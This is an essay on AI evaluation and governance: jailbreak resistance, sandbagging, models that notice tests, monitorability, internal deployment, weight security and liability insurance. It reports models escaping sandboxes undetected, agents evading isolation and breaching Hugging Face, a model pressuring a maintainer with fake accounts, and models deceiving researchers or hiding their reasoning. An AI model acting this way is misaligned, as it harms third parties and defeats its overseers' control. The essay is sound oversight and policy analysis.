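In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2's capabilities in a biology trial. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. In one scenario, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model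 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 was bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, which the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version defines as functionally replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The trial is decent evidence that the model saves people time, but weaker evidence of how much, since people often misjudge how they would have managed alone. A comparison group working without the model would give a firmer answer.

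A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to help with something it is supposed to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, records how long its staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the British government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. Needing a few hours of expert work will deter casual misusers but is unlikely to deter a state.

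Safeguards also have to let ordinary work through. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to send requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and sometimes caught harmless requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards on Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A good safeguard result can therefore justify selling a model whose capability results look alarming, but not publishing its weights, since the safeguards may not survive that.

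The clearest evidence in 2026 of how a model behaves came from an accident. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

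Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because few customers ask a model with its safeguards off to hack something.

### Why users may find abilities that testers missed

To get a model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation, testers have to find good prompts, connect the model to suitable software and give it enough time and computing power. In Anthropic's biology trial, the teams reported significant operational problems, and the system card attributes some of them to the product and its tools rather than to the model's ability. Another group with better tools might have scored higher using the same weights.

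After release, many more people work on elicitation, and they share what they learn. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failings that currently hold these models back, and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. A test result is therefore most reliable on the day of the test and becomes less reliable as tools improve. Regular retests can help while the model stays on the developer's servers, but for an open-weight model they can only provide a warning.

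A model sometimes changes between testing and release. AISI first reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes a substantial gap in ability between that version and the final one. A mandate for early access gives testers more time, but the model they test may be unfinished. Waiting for the final version leaves them too little time. The sensible compromise is to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

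Testers also depend on the developer for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given AISI's work, but AISI has no power to demand access to a model, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without AISI's tests.

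A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as one limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities may not solve this problem, because the model would be working against the testers.

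### Models that suspect a test

A model can behave differently in a test simply because it recognises the test, without hiding any ability. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell a test from real use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

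AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, tracks several properties that help a monitor, often a second AI model, catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured these properties during AISI's pre-release tests. Their technical report for the study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

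In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the same study Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. This matters because testers often read a model's reasoning to learn whether it suspects a test, and a model that can do more without writing anything down gives them less to read.

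The 96% figure measures how often the possibility came up, not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic has come closer to measuring the latter by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

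Models may behave better when they think they are being tested. In an earlier study, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

The hacking incident suggests the opposite. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. So believing that it is in a test can make a model behave worse, and the belief it states may not explain its behaviour at all.

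Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could dismiss every bad result as an artefact of the test while accepting every good one, even though the model may have suspected a test in both cases.

More realistic tests should make a model less suspicious, but they can also be more dangerous. AISI gave the model internet access in its hacking exercise so that it would have the tools of a real attacker, and the model used that access to reach real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. Those controls are necessary, but they may also make it easier for a model to notice that it is being tested.

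Monitoring after release could catch some of what the tests miss, but AISI's December results are discouraging there too. In its weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

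### False alarms and misses

A test can let a dangerous model through or hold back a safe one. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 18 | 98 |
| Released | 2 | 882 |

That is a good test by most standards, yet it holds back more than five safe models for each dangerous one it stops. The reason is that there are so many more safe models to make mistakes about. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly flags, the number of safe models held back for each dangerous one is

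*f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*).

With the same test, the ratio falls to 1 if a tenth of models are dangerous and rises to 22 if only one in 200 is. A good test can therefore produce many false alarms, and acting on its results can still be good policy. In the example, holding back every flagged model is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than about 5.4 times the harm done by delaying a safe one. This is easily true if the delay is one month and the dangerous model could help to kill thousands of people, but it may not be true if the ban is indefinite and the danger is a modest increase in online fraud.

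A second test can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two tests make mistakes independently. If officials hold back only models that fail both tests, the number of safe models held back drops from 98 to about 10, but about four dangerous models get through instead of two. If they hold back models that fail either test, a dangerous model almost never gets through, but 186 safe ones are held back. In practice the mistakes will often coincide, because a model that recognises one laboratory's tests will probably recognise another's. A second test built on the same methods then helps much less than in this example.

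Nobody knows the values of *s* and *f*. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. If 2% of models were dangerous, a sample of 30 would contain 0.6 dangerous models on average, far too few to measure how many the tests miss. Testers can plant known flaws in a model and see whether their colleagues find them, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

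### Whether test results change releases

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. During internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

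The case shows that a conduct test can stop the release of a valuable model, even without a legal duty, when the developer takes the result seriously. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a developer has more to lose, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public also has no way to count the bad test results that companies accepted.

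More often, a test changes the terms of a release. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessors and chose a wider safety margin for its safeguards, accepting that they would block some harmless uses. After disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, including AISI's, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", but still released the model on 1 September.

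Government testers have also influenced safeguards. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their models' protections. The 40-fold rise in the time needed for a universal jailbreak is consistent with this. But companies also have their own reasons to improve safeguards, so AISI's findings explain only part of the improvement, and it is hard to know how much.

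These decisions would be easier to judge if developers said in advance which results would stop a release. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the second biological threshold, but complains that Anthropic never said what score would have reached it. Scores rise a little with each model, so without a fixed cutoff the company can decide each time that the latest increase was too small to matter.

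### The two institutes and who tests first

AISI, founded in November 2023, describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It has evaluated about 30 systems in two years, or more than one a month. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

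Evaluators' workload is growing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due the following month. If each had gone through the 30-day review that the June executive order allows, OpenAI's reviews alone would have overlapped. A single accident can also halt much of a tester's work. After the hacking incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the beginning of October.

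Because capacity is so limited, it would make sense for the two governments to share the work, but in September they disagreed over it. Early that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before AISI tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

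The American request had some logic, since Washington has good reason to want to know before any foreign government, even a friendly one, if a model can find serious flaws in American infrastructure. But if the two reviews happen one after the other, either the release has to wait longer or the second tester gets whatever time is left, which could easily be none if the developer is in a hurry. It would be better for both reviews to start at the same time and for the American side to restrict any findings it considers too sensitive to share. The smaller institute would gain most from this, since it could rely on the larger one for tests it lacks the staff to run.

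### What more money or time would fix

More money would help most with elicitation. A low score is more believable when engineers have built good tools for the model, and extra runs make it easier to detect behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts. Money would also pay for secure test environments realistic enough that models are less likely to identify them as tests. These are problems of staffing and equipment, and CAISI in particular could usefully spend much more on them.

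Extra time would let testers run projects longer than 16 hours and repeat their work on the final version of the model. It would do little about the tools that users invent after release. Addressing those requires retests and a developer that can still withdraw users' access. A longer review also cannot guarantee that testers get access to the weights or to the model without its safeguards, because the developer has to grant that access or a law has to require it.

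Models' suspicion that they are being tested is mainly a research problem. Better test environments may help for a while, but more capable models will probably get better at recognising those too. Researchers need ways to measure how much suspicion changes behaviour, or to train models that behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. Until they can do one of these, a clean conduct result for a model like Mythos 5.2 should count for less than an equally clean result for an older model that rarely noticed it was being tested.

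## What continues inside the developer while release is held back

When a law applies only to deployment, withholding a model protects the public from people who would have misused it, but doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. The developer can also continue its research at full speed, using the withheld model.

### The gap between internal and public models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. These models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring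 them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous and don't quantify the gap, but there is public evidence of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven for more than 150 years. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.

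The gap widens faster when internal research speeds up, and AI now does some of that research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic. It reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the previous one.

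If a developer holds a model back for six months while its research runs at twice the old pace, the public will be a year behind the developer's best work at release, measured at the old pace. METR estimates a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, which would put the public between seven and seventeen months behind. Including other companies' models lowers the estimated speed-up to 1.4 times, which would put the public about eight months behind.

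The size of the effect is very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

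A developer's internal models can also pass a warning level months before outsiders hear about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published that view on 5 November, almost four months later.

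### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) at first described the most capable model involved as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May, during training, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task) left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but by the end of May they had found ways around both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who dealt with the server's outage in early July did not know how significant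 it was. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents had restored their message board and their internet access.

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, a model must attack flawed software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents searched for the answers elsewhere. They took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

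Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew who was behind the attack. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

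Restricting access to AI can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial frontier models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. OpenAI later gave the company's security team access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders, but such programmes work best if defenders join before an attack.

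A release test would not have applied to the main model in this breach, because OpenAI had no plans to sell it. Testing the model also gave it the opportunity for the breach. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full hacking ability, as an evaluation mandate requires. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

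OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, a company can guard an internal model less well than one it sells.

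Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI adopted these measures itself and can relax them.

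### How the rules treat internal use

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer's own use is therefore not deployment, however many employees or automated agents are involved. The bill still requires a large developer's safety framework to cover all its frontier models and explain how the developer decides whether to use each one internally. The developer makes that decision using its own risk thresholds, although federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the framework.

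The bill also counts loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. If the model in the July breach had passed the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours. Officials would then have learned of the danger sooner, but only after the models had broken into Hugging Face.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to consider their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and to regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess risks during development as well as after release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on models before they go on the market, so the Act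 probably doesn't cover a prototype that a company never means to sell.

| Rule | Duty concerning internal use | Official power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Assess risks and send summaries to the state | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess risks during development; proceed only if acceptable | Little before a model reaches the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Explain how the developer decides on internal use | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk |
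| SAFE AI draft | Government testing before internal deployment | Model must meet government standards |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so the SAFE draft goes furthest of the December bills on internal use. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed going further than current law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants developers to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. He would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block internal training and use that pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead have required the government to seek a court order to block them.

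Amodei also calls for independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can examine models before release, including models that will never be sold.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage.

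Training could continue while release is held back. A ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and research methods would keep improving during the ban, so capabilities might jump when training resumed.

This rule would slow the use of new models in research, but it would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during training and testing. Preventing another requires standards for how developers isolate and monitor models at those stages. On 12 October, AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier AI developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to develop them.

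### Guarding the weights

Withholding a model makes its weights more attractive to steal. Once a model is on sale, a rival can distil it and a government can study what it does. Before then, theft is the only quick way to get its abilities, since independent development takes much longer. The weights also become more valuable if the developer keeps improving the model while competitors have nothing new to distil. A long hold also gives thieves more time. If they had a 2% chance of success each month, they would have about a 22% chance over a year.

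Holding back release can also make a model easier to secure, because an internal model can run on fewer machines than one that serves millions of customers, and fewer people need access to it. That advantage shrinks as the company uses the model across its own research. The July agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a human intruder who found the same flaws could have done so too.

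The usual yardstick for weight security is a scale that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. Its five levels describe the attackers that a developer should be able to keep out:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
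| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop most non-state attackers but did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The weight files are so large that a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft.

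Both Anthropic's models and the hacking help available to a thief have become far more capable since then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November 2026 that the next generation would require better security and alignment than Anthropic then had. OpenAI says it has been tightening access to its weights since the breach. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to report any theft, but the July text does not specify a required level of security.

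### Anthropic's voluntary slowdown

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The November sequel announced that Anthropic itself was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

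Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause has the same limitation as a legal hold on release, because the company still has the models. A third measure partly addresses that limitation. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable AI. The company describes the wait as an experiment.

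Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of these steps for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's computer model simulates how AI speeds up AI research and how that research produces better AI. In this model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

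The estimate is so low because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, then use what they find when the run begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on their later training. Outsiders can't easily check this. If research did stop, or if progress depended entirely on the delayed run, the delay could set Anthropic back the full six weeks.

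The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During each wait, research continues using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

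Amodei proposes that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. That is much shorter than the extra year or two that the September essay hoped to gain. All these figures come from a single model with wide ranges around its medians, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates. In that comparison, repeated limits on research use do better than a one-off delay to training.

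Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost, but a company can give up a good part of its lead without delaying dangerous capabilities by much, especially if its rivals do not slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement to slow down, because making the risk very small would take many more years than the American lead over China allows.

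Many people inside the companies also doubt that one developer can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research everywhere at once.

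## How an insurance obligation would restrain developers

Holding a model back from release does little to prevent accidents inside the company, such as the July breach of Hugging Face. Insurance could cover those accidents, because a company can owe damages for harm done by a model it never sold. The year before the breach, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gave a very similar case as an example of a catastrophic accident: a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

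Under liability law, a developer owes damages for the harm its models do. Compulsory insurance makes payment credible because an insurer has promised to pay with its own money. To limit its losses, the insurer charges more for riskier conduct and sets conditions, such as tighter security or outside testing. If the law also requires insurance before release, a developer can't legally release a model that no insurer will cover.

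### Liability has to come first

Insurance does little to restrain a developer that is unlikely to be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that expects no judgments against it has no reason to buy cover. Forcing it to buy cover doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer that expects few claims will charge a low premium however dangerous the model is, and has no reason to demand safety measures. A developer might escape liability because of existing law, weak enforcement, a federal law that overrides state law, or a safe harbour (a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions).

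Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price because both make a company pay in proportion to the harm it causes. They consider a direct tax on AI risk impractical, since nobody can measure the risk in advance. An insurer would also have to estimate that risk, though it can start with a rough premium and correct it every year.

American liability law is currently a weak basis for an insurance obligation. The Trump administration favors liability, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or its customer pays when an AI agent causes damage. Congress could settle some of this. The Senate draft that Stan covered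 in September included a duty of care for AI companies, and in October a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

No jurisdiction now requires frontier developers to insure against the harm their models could do. California, New York and Illinois have the main American state laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act and China's interim measures don't require model developers to carry insurance either. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) proposes amending the July text of the FRONTIER Act to add such a requirement.

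### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. It can lose no more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than that. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental accidents, including a 2019 study of oil drilling by Judson Boomhower. The study also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

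Insurance might help when a developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. In an invented example, a developer has $20 billion in assets and, each year, a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an expected $250 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so the measure would save it an expected $10 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it.

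Now suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover and the insurer charges twice its expected loss. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million a year, so the premium is $200 million. Halving the chance of disaster cuts the premium by $100 million. It also saves the developer $10 million as before, because the developer still pays for harm above the policy limit until its own money runs out. The total saving is $110 million, so the measure is barely worth buying.

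The developer would gain only slightly from adopting the measure, and will not adopt it if the insurer cannot observe it or gives credit for less than nine-tenths of its effect. In a disaster, the policy and the developer's assets would cover $120 billion of the $500 billion, leaving the other $380 billion unpaid.

More generally, let *A* be the developer's assets, *K* the required cover, *m* the ratio of the premium to the insurer's expected loss, and *d* the amount by which a safety measure reduces the yearly chance of disaster. As long as the harm exceeds *K* + *A*, the measure saves the developer

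*d*(*mK* + *A*)

a year. In the example *d* is 0.0005, so the measure pays for itself only if *mK* + *A* is at least $200 billion.

| Required cover | Premium | Yearly saving to the developer | Does it buy the $100 million measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 million | No |
| $2 billion | Twice expected loss | $12 million | No |
| $20 billion | Twice expected loss | $30 million | No |
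| $100 billion | Equal to expected loss | $60 million | No |
| $100 billion | Twice expected loss | $110 million | Yes |

If insurers charged only the expected loss, requiring even $100 billion of cover would not restrain developers enough. Sufficient restraint depends on the margin insurers add, which is a little uncomfortable because regulators usually try to keep that margin down.

The $100 billion policy is also far bigger than anything on sale. Trout estimates that the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to go public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

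Actual premiums for a new and frightening risk would probably be much higher than twice the expected loss. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, the same as the $100 billion policy in the example. The developer would adopt the safety measure if doing so halved that premium. But much of such a high premium reflects the insurer's own uncertainty, so a safety measure might hardly change it. Weil sees this surcharge for uncertainty as a tax on opacity, which developers can reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate.

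The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout concludes that insurance would do little about judgment-proofness in companies of that size, and much more in smaller frontier companies. Based on the figures available in mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI probably lacked the cash to pay such a judgment but might have raised it from investors, and both have grown a great deal since.

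Trout still thinks insurance would make large developers more careful, for other reasons. Companies racing for market share underinvest in safety research that their rivals could copy. The most successful developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a premium makes it pay now for a risk it would otherwise dismiss. This argument holds even if the developer isn't short of money, but only if the insurer judges the danger better than the developer does.

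### Strict liability with a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modelled on the law for American nuclear power. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business using its model. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

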